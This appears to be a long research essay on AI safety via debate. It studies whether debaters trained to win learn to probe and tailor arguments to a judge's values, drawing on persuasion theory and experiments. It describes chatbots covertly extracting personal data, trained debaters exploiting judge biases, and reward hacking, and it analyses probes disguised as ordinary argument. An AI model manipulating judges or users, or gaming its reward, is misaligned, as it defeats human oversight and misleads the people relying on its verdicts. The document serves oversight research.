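At q = 0.5, the question identifies the judge no better than a coin toss, and A wins 45% of the time. At q = 0.8, A wins 54% of the time. Even if A could identify every judge correctly, it would win only 60% of the time, because matching the framing to the judge doesn't guarantee a win.

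This assumes that A gets the information before its first speech and without using up a round. In a three-round debate, A may have to use one round to get it. Suppose A's chance of winning starts at 30% and rises by 10 percentage points for each round it argues in the matching framing, so that three such rounds give 60% as before. If A uses the first round only to ask its question, two rounds remain, and its chance is 0.3 + 0.2q. If it puts both framings into the first speech, it gets half the benefit of a matching round while it waits for the judge's reaction.

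| What A does | Chance of winning | At q = 0.8 | At q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses a framing and keeps to it | 0.45 | 45% | 45% |
| Learns the type before the first speech, at no cost | 0.3 + 0.3q | 54% | 60% |
| Spends the first round on a question | 0.3 + 0.2q | 46% | 50% |
| Uses both framings first, then the one the judge seems to prefer | 0.35 + 0.2q | 51% | 55% |

Spending a whole round on probing helps A only if q is above 0.75, and at 0.8 it gains A only one point. A debater trained to win would therefore have more reason to probe with moves that also advance its case, and an observer would find those probes the hardest to identify. A debater can also learn the judge's views without probing if the judge asks a revealing question unprompted.

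Probing helps less if A already has a good idea of the judge's values. Suppose a profile makes A 90% confident that the judge is fairness-minded. If the answer to a question with q = 0.8 then points to liberty, A should lower its confidence to 69%, but it will still choose fairness. Since no answer would change A's choice, probing doesn't help. Probing matters most when a debater faces an unfamiliar judge and has to choose between framings that it can't fit into one speech.

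### Which framing moved the judge?

If the judge states a credence after every round, as in the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the debater can measure the effect of what it just said. The change in log-odds is a better measure than the change in percentage points, because moving a judge from 10% to 25% takes more evidence than moving the same judge from 25% to 40%. The log-odds of a credence p are ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], and under Bayes' rule an independent piece of evidence adds the same amount to them whatever the starting credence.

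Suppose a judge initially thinks debater A's answer is 10% likely to be correct. A argues from fairness in the first round and from liberty in the second.

| Stage | Credence in A's answer | Odds | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 10% | 1 to 9 | |
| After the fairness speech | 25% | 1 to 3 | +1.10 |
| After the liberty speech | 40% | 2 to 3 | +0.69 |

Each speech gained 15 points, but the fairness speech tripled the odds and the liberty speech only doubled them. If another speech of either kind multiplied the odds by the same factor as before, fairness would take the judge to 67% in the last round and liberty to 57%. A should go back to fairness, although the argument may not work as well the second time.

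A should not rely heavily on this comparison. The credence after each round reflects B's speech as well as A's, so fairness may look strong only because B answered it badly. Suppose a fairness-minded judge's odds triple after a fairness speech and double after a liberty speech, while a liberty-minded judge's odds double after a fairness speech and triple after a liberty speech. Suppose also that everything else in a round adds normally distributed noise to the log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The credences in the table should then make A only about 66% confident that the judge is fairness-minded.

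### Probing without a plan

A debater that tends to take up whatever the judge last mentioned will match its framing to the judge more often than it would by chance, even if nobody programmed these calculations into it and it doesn't intend to probe.

Training could produce a more elaborate version. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) review how an agent with memory, trained on many tasks of one class, learns to use its early experience in a new task to adapt later in that task. The agent behaves as if it had a probabilistic model of the possibilities. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved much like agents that apply Bayes' rule perfectly.

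A debater trained against many different judges faces a similar problem. Its options are framings, and the judge's reactions are evidence of how well each one works. It could learn to open with both framings because debates that began that way tended to end in wins. Training would then have reinforced the opening because it revealed the judge's values, even if the debater never explicitly aimed to find them out. This is an inference from much simpler tasks, and a three-round debate gives the debater very little experience of each judge to learn from.

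The verdict alone is also a poor guide for training, because it doesn't show which speech won the debate. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in conversations with one persuader. The researchers trained a small language model to persuade a larger one, which played listeners with different hidden reasons for resisting, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure. After each reply, they asked a temporary copy of the listener three yes-or-no questions, including whether it was becoming more open to the proposal. They rewarded the persuader for changes in the answers as well as for the final outcome.

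The persuader trained in this way won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained on outcomes alone and 25.8% for the best of five existing models tested without extra training. The persuader never saw the listener's answers to the three questions, so within a conversation it had to rely on what the listener said. It faced no opponent, and real people may be harder to read than a language model following written rules about how to resist. Still, the experiment suggests what debaters could learn from credences stated every round. Michael and colleagues similarly recommend training debaters with a reward after each turn, based on a prediction of the final outcome.

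### Asking well and using the answer

Finding out what someone values and acting on it are different skills, and an AI system may be much better at one than the other. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured them separately. A persuader had to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affected three things the listener might like or dislike, such as the speed of AI development. The listener lacked four of the nine relevant facts. The listener chose the persuader's proposal if the persuader disclosed the right two, but chose another if it disclosed all four.

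In the first experiment, the listener was a program that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered anything, and always chose the best proposal given its values and information. When the persuader could see the listener's values and knowledge, OpenAI's model o3 succeeded 65% of the time and people 22%. When the persuader had to ask, o3 fell to 6%, no better than chance, while people succeeded 29% of the time. In that condition, people made an average of 6.1 enquiries and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 made 4.7 enquiries and disclosed 5.3 facts. o3 seems to have started disclosing facts before it knew enough about the listener. In the terms of the car-ban example, o3 was good at choosing a framing when q was 1 but bad at raising q. o3 dates from April 2025, and later models may well ask better questions.

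The results changed when people played the listener and acted on values the researchers had assigned to them. With those values hidden from the persuaders, o3 succeeded 51% of the time and humans 34%. Seeing the values did not reliably help o3 or the human persuaders. Moore and colleagues suggest that human listeners may reveal things without being asked, or respond to rhetoric that would not have affected the program. The samples were small, with 43 conversations for o3 and 44 for human persuaders, partly because the researchers had to drop many trials in which the listener's first choice did not fit the assigned values.

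This suggests that in debate, a talkative judge could make up for a debater's poor questions. It also means that a debater can win without using what the judge revealed.

### When the judge knows about the probing

So far the judge has responded naturally. A judge who suspects that A is trying to find out which framing will work could refuse to answer or mislead A. If fairness-minded judges ask about drivers' freedom as often as liberty-minded judges do, q falls to 0.5 and A again wins 45% of the time.

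However, a judge who cares about fairness but hides it by asking about drivers' freedom will get an answer about freedom instead of fairness. If arguments framed to match the judge's views win because they supply facts the judge needs, the judge should be frank, but if they win by playing on the judge's sympathies, the judge has a reason to hide those sympathies.

In Bayesian persuasion, a related problem in economics, a sender decides how much of what it knows to disclose to a receiver, who then acts. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues prove in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (2017) that, in their setting, the sender gains nothing by first asking what the receiver wants. A single disclosure that is the same for every receiver can achieve anything that disclosures tailored to the receiver's answer can.

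A small example shows why asking can fail. Suppose a sender wants approval for a project whose benefit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the sender will learn the benefit. The receiver is equally likely to be easy or demanding. An easy receiver approves if the expected benefit is at least 0.7, and a demanding one approves if it is at least 0.8.

If the sender knew it faced the easy receiver, it would reveal only whether the benefit was above 0.4. Benefits above 0.4 average 0.7, which is just enough for this receiver to approve, so it would approve 60% of the time. If the sender knew it faced the demanding receiver, it would reveal only whether the benefit was above 0.6. Those benefits average 0.8, so this receiver would approve 40% of the time. Overall, the sender would get approval 50% of the time.

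Now suppose the sender has to ask the receiver how demanding it is. The easy receiver does better by claiming to be demanding, because it then approves only projects with an average benefit of 0.8, well above its own threshold. Both receivers therefore get the same message and approve 40% of the time. The sender could have got that result by telling everyone whether the benefit was above 0.6. According to the theorem, no set of questions and tailored messages can beat the best single announcement, which here gives 40%.

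The 2016 working-paper version sets out the general argument in full. Let r be the receiver's threshold. For a given report and way of responding to the messages, the receiver approves with a fixed probability, and raising r lowers its expected gain by the increase times that probability. The gain is thus a straight line in r. Each receiver picks the report that suits it best, so U(r), the gain of a receiver with threshold r, is the highest of these lines at each r and is therefore convex. It must also lie between what the receiver would get with no information and with full information.

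Kolotilin and colleagues show that a single disclosure can produce any curve that meets these conditions. The slope of the curve at r equals minus the probability that a receiver whose threshold is r approves. If tailored and untailored disclosure give the same curve, each kind of receiver approves equally often under both, and the sender does equally well.

### Which assumptions a debate breaks

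The theorem would be reassuring if debates met its conditions, but human judges break most of them.

| Assumption | In a debate with a human judge |
|---|---|
| The receiver has two options | True if the judge only picks an answer, but not if the final credence counts |
| One uncertain quantity matters, and payoffs are linear in it | Doubtful, since judges with different values may care about different facts |
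| Sender and receiver start with the same beliefs about that quantity, and the receiver's type is independent of it | False if the judge has misconceptions about the facts |
| The sender commits to a disclosure rule, which the receiver knows | False, since the debater writes each speech after seeing the judge's response |
| The receiver updates by Bayes' rule | Often false, since people may respond to wording that carries no information |
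| The receiver chooses its report strategically | True only of a judge who realises how the debater could use the answer |
| One sender controls all the information | False, since the other debater also speaks and can adapt too |

The most important difference is probably that judges reveal their values without meaning to, while the theorem covers a receiver who decides what to report. If a judge's wording reveals their values, the debater is closer to the sender who already knows the receiver's type, and in the example that sender got 50% instead of 40%.

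Framing causes a different problem because a Bayesian receiver responds only to information, so presenting the same facts in terms of fairness or liberty would make no difference. In the car-ban example, the matching framing doubles A's chance of winning. A Bayesian judge could respond that way if the two framings revealed different facts, but if only the wording differed, the theorem would not apply to A's gain.

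The number of options also matters. In a published supplement to the article (2017), Kolotilin and colleagues show that with three options, asking can leave the sender strictly better off. The sender gives one kind of receiver useful detail about when to choose the middle option over the lowest, and in return that receiver accepts a slightly exaggerated recommendation of the highest option. Another kind of receiver has no use for the detail and chooses a different disclosure rule. A debater whose score depends on the judge's exact credence, as it did for Michael and colleagues, faces a judge with many more than three options.

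Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design*, reach a similar conclusion in a setting with any finite number of options. Their sender publishes a menu of disclosure rules and then asks for the receiver's type, which allows the sender to increase its expected payoff. Asking also lets a computer find the best menu efficiently, when even a roughly optimal disclosure rule can be intractable to find without asking. Kolotilin and colleagues' result therefore depends on their particular setting and is not a general guarantee against probing.

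Debate breaks some of these models' assumptions in ways that should work against the debater. In the models, the sender benefits from being able to commit, because the receiver then knows exactly how far to trust each message. A debater can't commit in this way, so a wary judge can discount what it says. An opponent who fills in what the debater leaves out would weaken its position further.

### One answer, two uses

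Suppose A asks the judge whether the harm from traffic or the use of the street matters more, and the judge says the harm. A then presents figures on air pollution in poor districts. An honest adviser would do the same. As in the medicine debate, the transcript doesn't show whether the judge's answer also led A to drop a stronger argument or keep quiet about a weakness in its case.

Asking about the judge's values doesn't show that A is dishonest, because an honest debater may also need to know them and could ask the same questions in the same words. Michael and colleagues even suggest that the rules might let debaters question the judge before committing to an answer.

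Researchers could test whether A used the judge's answer by rerunning the debate from the same point with a different reply from the judge. A used the answer if it switches to liberty when the judge says that use of the street matters more, but not if it presents the pollution figures whatever the judge says. Using the answer doesn't alone count against A, because responding to the judge is the purpose of an interactive debate. It would be more worrying if A made incompatible factual claims in the two versions, or admitted a weakness in its case only to the judge who wouldn't mind it.

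In a debate with no correct answer, researchers could test whether the adaptation harmed the judge by showing the judge both of A's cases in full, along with B's replies to each, and checking whether the verdict changes. If it does, the first verdict depended on A leaving something out, although the second would still depend on the judge's values.

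## Do AI systems draw out people's views and adapt to them in conversation?

Probing helps a debater only if the judge reveals something, the debater changes its case in response, and the new case persuades the judge more than the old one would have. Researchers have studied all three steps, but mostly in conversations between one AI system and one person. There is good evidence that people answer an AI system's questions and that models adapt to a listener whose views they know. It is much less clear whether adapting makes them more persuasive.

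### Getting people to reveal things

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of twelve chatbots, built by combining three openly available models with four sets of instructions. One set produced an ordinary chatbot. The others told the chatbot to collect personal information by asking outright, by helping with the user's request and then asking, or by also offering sympathy, reassurance and stories about other people. Participants could talk about anything they liked and learned the study's purpose only afterwards.

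All three kinds of data-collecting chatbot obtained significantly more personal information than the ordinary one. More than 90% of their users disclosed something, and more than 80% responded to every request. The researchers also offered people an optional form before the chat, in return for a more personalised conversation. Only 24% gave any information on the form, and 6% completed all of it.

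The ordinary chatbot rarely asked for personal data, so the gap between it and the others may only show that people answer when asked. Comparing the data-collecting chatbots with each other is more useful, since they all asked about equally often. The two blunter kinds collected the most, but their users found the questions less relevant and more often admitted to giving false or incomplete answers. The researchers could check a sample of these admissions against recruitment records, and they confirmed that 40 people had lied. Of these, 33 had talked to one of the blunter chatbots and only four to the sympathetic one. Users trusted the sympathetic chatbot about as much as the ordinary one.

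A debater that openly questions a judge may face a similar trade-off between getting more answers and getting reliable ones. In the car-ban example, false answers would lower q, the probability that the judge's response identifies their values correctly. But the participants mostly disclosed facts such as their age, hobbies and country, which are different from a judge's leaning. Judges may be more willing to reveal their leaning, because part of their job is to tell the debaters what is still unclear.

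*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) includes a condition that comes closer to drawing out opinions. GPT-4 tried to change participants' views on immigration or school teaching through a motivational interview, a counselling technique in which the interviewer asks people about their own experiences and conflicting beliefs instead of presenting arguments. GPT-4 supplied no arguments of its own and worked with whatever the participants said. It followed the technique well enough that its side of the interviews looked much the same whether it was pushing a liberal or a conservative position.

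A model can carry on this kind of questioning when instructed to. But participants had to complete six turns before they could continue with the survey, so the experiment doesn't show how long people would tolerate it. It also doesn't show whether a model would choose to ask questions without such instructions. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, o3 often started arguing before it had found out what the listener wanted.

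### Changing the case to suit the listener

Carro and colleagues tested what models do when they already have a description of the judge. They asked each model which side it would defend, both with a description of a judge who disagreed with it and with no description. All four models rarely abandoned their own view without the description, but did so much more often with it. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

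OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o changed sides more often in debate than in consultancy, where nobody would argue against them. The researchers had expected this, since a model facing an opponent has more reason to pick the side that is easier to win with. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash instead changed sides more often in consultancy.

The researchers told the models to convince the judge, so changing sides was a sensible way to do the task. They also gave the models the judge's views, which a debater in an interactive debate would have to work out from a comment or two. The models also chose their side, whereas a debater with an assigned side can adapt only its framing and its choice of arguments.

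That may matter a great deal, because the AI judge in this study picked the same answer about 85% of the time across repeated debates on the same question, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior views played a large part, although some answers may just have been easier to defend. If a judge's leaning settles most debates, a debater that can choose its side should find out the leaning first. A debater with an assigned side benefits from knowing the leaning only if better framing can overcome it, or if the judge was undecided to begin with.

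In another condition, Argyle's team gave GPT-4 a participant's demographic details and political views and told it to tailor a single message to that person. The researchers converted all the messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. The tailored messages formed a cluster separate from the generic ones. But when the researchers embedded one-sentence summaries of the main arguments, the two groups overlapped heavily. This suggests that GPT-4 changed the framing and kept much the same argument, though a one-sentence summary could leave out changes in the evidence GPT-4 mentioned.

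### Does tailoring make a case more persuasive?

Early studies disagreed about whether personalised messages are more persuasive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that personalised messages from ChatGPT influenced people more than generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, defended an experiment in which tailoring political messages to people's demographic details had made no difference, but warned that tailoring might have more effect with better models or methods. Matz's team was interested in matching messages to psychological profiles, which are closer than age or gender to what a debater would want to know about a judge.

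In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested the use of personal data in live debates. They paired 900 participants with either another person or GPT-4 to argue for about ten minutes over questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation, which came from a survey. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

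Participants who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data had 81% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than participants who debated a person without that data. When GPT-4 did not have the data, the odds were 22% higher than in the same human debates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human opponents did not measurably benefit from the data.

For probing, the important comparison is between GPT-4 with and without personal data. The article originally reported a significant advantage for personal data, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The estimated odds are still 48.7% higher with the data, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (P = 0.07), so the data may have helped a lot or not at all. GPT-4 was also trying to persuade its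 opponents, who had just spent ten minutes defending the other side. A judge has no side to defend and may be easier to persuade.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with AI models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers gave some models the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it, and trained others on such explanations together with nine further facts about each person, such as age and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect across all methods, and no method added more than one point. The average conversation moved people by about 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for roughly a twentieth of the effect.

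The small gain is the best evidence that tailoring adds little, because a person's own explanation of their view is about as much as a debater could hope to learn from a judge. But the experiment measures only what a profile adds to a conversation, and the models without a profile could also read the participant's replies and adapt to them. If people soon explained their views anyway, a profile would have given the model little extra information, and we would expect a small gain even if adapting during the conversation was very effective.

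The same study compared having a conversation with reading a 200-word message. Conversation was more persuasive by 2.94 points with GPT-4o and 3.60 points with GPT-4.5. This may be partly because the models could respond to what people said. But the conversations also lasted about seven turns on average, so the models had room for many more arguments and facts than the message contained.

Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage for conversation. Their two experiments, with over 1,800 Americans each, compared a generic message, a tailored message, a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case, and the motivational interview. Most of these moved people's views by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The tailored message and the persuasive conversation were not clearly better than the generic message, even though GPT-4 also had background information about the participant in the conversation.

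Argyle's experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points. They would have missed a gain from personalisation as small as 0.43 points, so the two sets of results on tailoring are compatible. But they should have detected a gain of 3 points from conversation. One possible explanation is that the core arguments in Argyle's experiments were much the same in every condition, while longer conversations with newer models gave people more new information. This is only a guess, because the countries, topics and models also differed.

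Techniques built around the listener did surprisingly badly in both studies. The motivational interview was often the least persuasive condition, and on immigration its effect on attitudes was not distinguishable from zero. In the British experiments, the researchers told some models to use deep canvassing (asking people about their experiences and listening without judgement) and others to use moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values). Both did worse than the instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". A model that uses its turns to ask questions has less room to argue, as in the car-ban example.

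### More facts, delivered faster

The instruction that worked best in the British experiments was to supply facts and evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which analysed 18,978 text conversations where AI systems or people tried to change someone's mind, mostly on political issues. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had picked the topics and had time to prepare, but the AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further.

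The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI system that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the system would have written in their place. The debaters also faced a restricted version of the system that, like people, wrote about 55 words a message and took a minute and a half to reply. The unrestricted version wrote 294 words almost instantly.

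The unrestricted AI systems beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The restricted version did about as well as the debaters, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better. The restriction had reduced checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for less, 75%, and people were almost unable to tell which persuaders had made more false claims.

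The researchers limited length and speed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. They also told the AI systems to rely on information, so the study offers little evidence about systems that try to draw people out. Its evidence on that approach comes from the human persuaders, who in 71% of their conversations reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied more on facts, but the persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to stories when facts were not working.

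Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why making more claims might help. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case. A third possibility is that more claims make a listener more likely to hear the argument that appeals to them most. If the third is right, an AI system with room to make many claims gets much of the benefit of tailoring without learning anything about the listener. For example, it can appeal to both fairness and liberty, with evidence for each, instead of choosing between them.

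Debaters usually have much less space to write, and an opponent challenges what they say. A debater that has to leave out most of its material has more reason to find out what the judge cares about. Salvi's experiment weakly supports this, since GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage and the estimated benefit of personal data was large but uncertain.

The 2026 study also followed up its participants on political issues five to ten months later. By then, the effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would not help much in debate, because the judge gives a verdict soon after the last speech, when any persuasive effect is probably near its strongest.

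### Would training to win teach a debater to probe?

Most of the models in these experiments were following instructions to persuade. A debater that developers train to win could learn to probe without any such instruction, provided that probing leads to more wins. In reinforcement learning, the system tries out moves and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A simple version changes the debater's parameters θ after each episode as follows:

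Δθ ∝ (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the debater makes move aₜ after the exchange so far, hₜ. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that would raise the logarithm of this probability fastest. R is the reward, say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and b is the average reward. After a win, R − b is positive, so every move the debater made becomes more likely, and after a loss every move becomes less likely.

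Every move receives the same reward, so an opening question gets as much credit for a win as the closing speech, even though it may not have helped in that debate. Over many debates, a question that makes no difference will appear in wins and losses about as often as other openings, while one that helps will appear in wins more often and so become more common.

A question helps only if the debater can use the answer, which it may not be able to do at the start of training. In the three-round version of the car-ban example, with q at 0.8, A has an even chance of picking the right framing if it ignores the judge's reaction.

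| A's opening | Chance of winning if A ignores the judge's reaction | Chance of winning if A adapts to it |
|---|---|---|
| One framing, which A keeps | 45% | 45% |
| A question to the judge | 40% | 46% |
| Both framings | 45% | 51% |

Early in training, asking a question lowers A's chance of winning from 45% to 40%, because A uses up a round and learns nothing from it. Training would therefore tend to discourage questions before A had learned to use the answers. It would not discourage opening with both framings, because that doesn't lower A's chance of winning. A could learn to follow the judge's reaction from judges who volunteer their views, and once it does, the same opening raises its chance of winning by 6 percentage points. On these assumptions, this is another reason to expect probes that look like ordinary argument.

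It would also take many debates. By the formula used earlier for Khan and colleagues' study, it takes about 1,080 debates with each opening to reliably distinguish a 51% win rate from a 45% one. It takes nearly 39,000 to distinguish 46% from 45%, so a study could easily miss the small benefit of asking outright.

A debater can learn to probe a judge's views only if it trains with judges who respond between rounds and have different values. If it trains with a single judge, it can learn that judge's preferences over many debates and build them into every speech without probing.

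In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues came close to testing what a reward for persuasion favours. They trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict from the exchange so far how persuaded the listener would be. At each turn, a persuader generated at least twelve possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This could have favoured questions that helped persuade the listener later in the conversation. For the open models they had adapted for conversation, the method raised persuasiveness by 2.3 points and the number of claims by about 1.15 per conversation, while slightly reducing accuracy. The paper's main results don't show whether the persuaders also asked more questions. The persuader itself didn't learn from the listener's reactions, because the prediction model only chose among its replies.

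In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained AI models to debate. One copy of a model solved a mathematics problem and another argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker AI judge read both and gave eight separate verdicts on whether the solver's answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the share against it. For comparison, the researchers also trained a solver without a critic, using the same judge's verdicts.

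The solver without a critic soon learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is called reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued.

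The judge in this experiment never speaks before the verdict, and its parameters don't change during training, so the debaters had nothing to probe. The result doesn't show whether debate training stays safe when there is something to probe. But the training method could reinforce probing in an interactive debate. In a version with a rebuttal, the solver's opening and rebuttal receive the same reward. Training also generates several alternative moves from the same point in a debate, which should make it easier to detect which one led to a better verdict. Averaging eight verdicts reduces the noise further.

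The critic found a weakness in the judge without the help of questions. In early trials with no word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Trained debaters have learned to exploit AI judges in other experiments too. Kenton and colleagues solved the length problem by penalising critiques that went over a limit of up to 150 words. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking without some such restriction, but acknowledge that the limits can stop a critic from explaining itself properly. In an interactive debate, tight limits might have another drawback, since a debater with fewer words has more reason to find out which arguments the judge favours.

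Researchers could test whether training teaches debaters to probe judges' views by training one group with judges who hold different values and comment between rounds, and another group with the same judges kept silent. Both groups would then debate before new judges who comment. If the first group more often opened with moves that brought out the judges' values, and changed its later speeches to match the responses, training would have taught it to probe.

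## Does the opposing debater cancel the advantage?

A debater that learned to probe would still face an opponent who also hears the judge's answers. If debater A asks the judge whether fairness or liberty matters more, debater B can also build its next speech around the reply. Because the reward is zero-sum, B has an incentive to object when A asks a leading question or slants its case. B could tell the judge that A opened with an argument from liberty, asked what the judge cared about, and has not mentioned liberty since. If this works, the judge can speak freely, because anything they reveal helps both sides equally and each debater watches for slanting by the other.

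In consultancy, no opposing debater challenges the consultant. In 90 of the consultancies in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant happened to argue for it. The judge ended with the right answer in only 19% of these. The published figures imply that, in debates, about 45% of the judges who began with the wrong answer ended with the right one.

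However, consultants who argued against a judge's mistake corrected it 75% of the time, so across all consultancies, judges abandoned wrong answers about as often as in debates. The opponent made a difference to judges who began with the right answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when people judged claims about unfamiliar technologies.

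| Study | Procedure | Judges who moved from wrong to right | Judges who moved from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 17% | 10% |
| | Consultancy | 18% | 19% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 21% | 4% |
| | Consultancy | 20% | 23% |

An opponent therefore seems to help mainly by stopping a single persuasive speaker from talking judges out of correct answers. That is a strong argument for debate over consultancy, but neither comparison varied what the debaters knew, so neither rules out that a debater gains an advantage from knowing the judge's leaning.

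### A break-even formula

Two debaters can benefit unequally from hearing the same remark. In the car-ban example, learning the judge's type before the first speech raised A's chance of winning by 0.3(q − ½), where q is the probability that the judge's question correctly identifies the judge's values.

Now apply the same reasoning to a question with a correct answer. Suppose the dishonest debater gains d(q − ½) from knowing the judge and the honest debater gains h(q − ½). The dishonest debater's gain lowers the judge's accuracy and the honest debater's gain raises it. Suppose also that the judge's questions clear up confusion, which adds b to accuracy. Letting the judge speak then changes accuracy by:

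b − (d − h)(q − ½)

If d is 0.3, h is 0.2 and q is 0.8, clarification must add more than 3 percentage points for interaction to be worthwhile. If the honest debater can't use the information, h is 0 and clarification must add more than 9 points. The table gives the break-even value of b for other cases, with d still at 0.3.

| Honest debater's h | q = 0.6 | q = 0.8 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
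| 0.2 | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
| 0.1 | 2 points | 6 points | 10 points |
| 0 | 3 points | 9 points | 15 points |

The argument that the opponent cancels the advantage depends on h being equal to d, as in the top row. If h is greater than d, the judge's disclosures improve accuracy even without clarification.

b and q will often rise together, because a pointed question gets a more useful answer and reveals more of the judge's views. Suppose a vague question adds 2 points with q at 0.6, and a pointed one adds 5 points with q at 0.8. If h is 0.2, the pointed question has a net gain of 2 points and the vague one a net gain of 1. If h is 0.1, the vague question has no net effect and the pointed one lowers accuracy by a point. So how frank a judge should be depends on how well the honest debater can use what it hears.

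No experiment has measured these quantities separately. Khan and colleagues found no difference between static and interactive debate, but they measured only the total. That total would be zero if b, d and h were all tiny or if the gains and losses cancelled out.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* comes closest to testing h against d. In its comparison, giving the debaters a profile of an AI judge barely changed accuracy. If h had been 0 and the profile had raised q from ½ to 1, accuracy would have fallen by 15 points, which the researchers would probably have noticed. They could easily have missed a fall of two or three points.

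### Who makes better use of the judge's remarks?

A dishonest debater can pick or make up whichever supporting story suits this judge, while the honest debater has to work with the facts that support the correct answer. So d may well be larger than h where nobody can check the story.

The honest debater also has less to gain when judges are usually right. Judges in the debates that Khan and colleagues ran were right 88% of the time, so knowing more about the judge could have won the honest debater at most another 12% of debates, while the dishonest debater could have won up to another 88%. When a judge leans strongly towards the wrong answer, the honest debater has more to gain than the dishonest one from finding out why.

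The honest debater should also do better when a remark reveals a factual mistake that it can correct with evidence. In the spy debate, both debaters learned that the judge had overlooked the line about small arms, but only A could point to the line. Rules that make evidence easy to check, such as marking verified quotations, should lower d without lowering h much.

The chance to reply matters too. In the mathematics debates that Kenton and colleagues used for training, the solver exploited weaker judges sooner, but adding another round of debate made up for this. The opponent can also exploit the judge, as the critic did in the early trials without word limits. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Zero-sum rewards encourage each debater to expose the other's tricks, but also to find its own.

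Exposing a tailored appeal may not achieve much anyway. The complaint takes up words that B could have used for its own case, and it works only if the judge agrees that A did something wrong. If B tells a judge who cares about fairness that A keeps appealing to fairness, the judge may only become more confident that A is discussing the right issue. Probes that look like ordinary argument are also the hardest for B to object to.

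### What would accuracy mean on a value question?

The formula applies only to questions with a correct answer, and whether to ban cars may not be one. Carro and colleagues kept to factual claims partly for this reason. They point out that a change in someone's view on a subjective question doesn't show that their judgement has improved, and they suggest that experiments on such questions would need other measures, such as bias and fairness.

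One possible standard is the verdict the same judge would reach after hearing every serious argument for each side in every framing. The side that would win this full hearing takes the place of the honest debater. Researchers could approximate the hearing by collecting the arguments from many debates on one question and letting a judge read them all without a time limit. They could then check how often verdicts in short debates match that judge's verdict.

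This standard respects the judge's values, which suits a question about the judge's own holiday. It suits the medicine case less well, because the judge is deciding for 4,000 patients and the full hearing probably wouldn't remove any prejudice they have. Researchers could instead use the majority verdict of a varied group of people after the same hearing, but then a judge with a minority view would count as mistaken even if they understood the arguments.

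### When both debaters follow the judge

Suppose the judge of the car-ban debate has made clear that they care most about fairness. A argues that poor households breathe other people's fumes, and B answers that night-shift cleaners can't get home without a car. Each tests the other's evidence, and neither gains an advantage from knowing the judge's views, so d equals h. But nobody asks whether a city should tell its residents how to travel at all.

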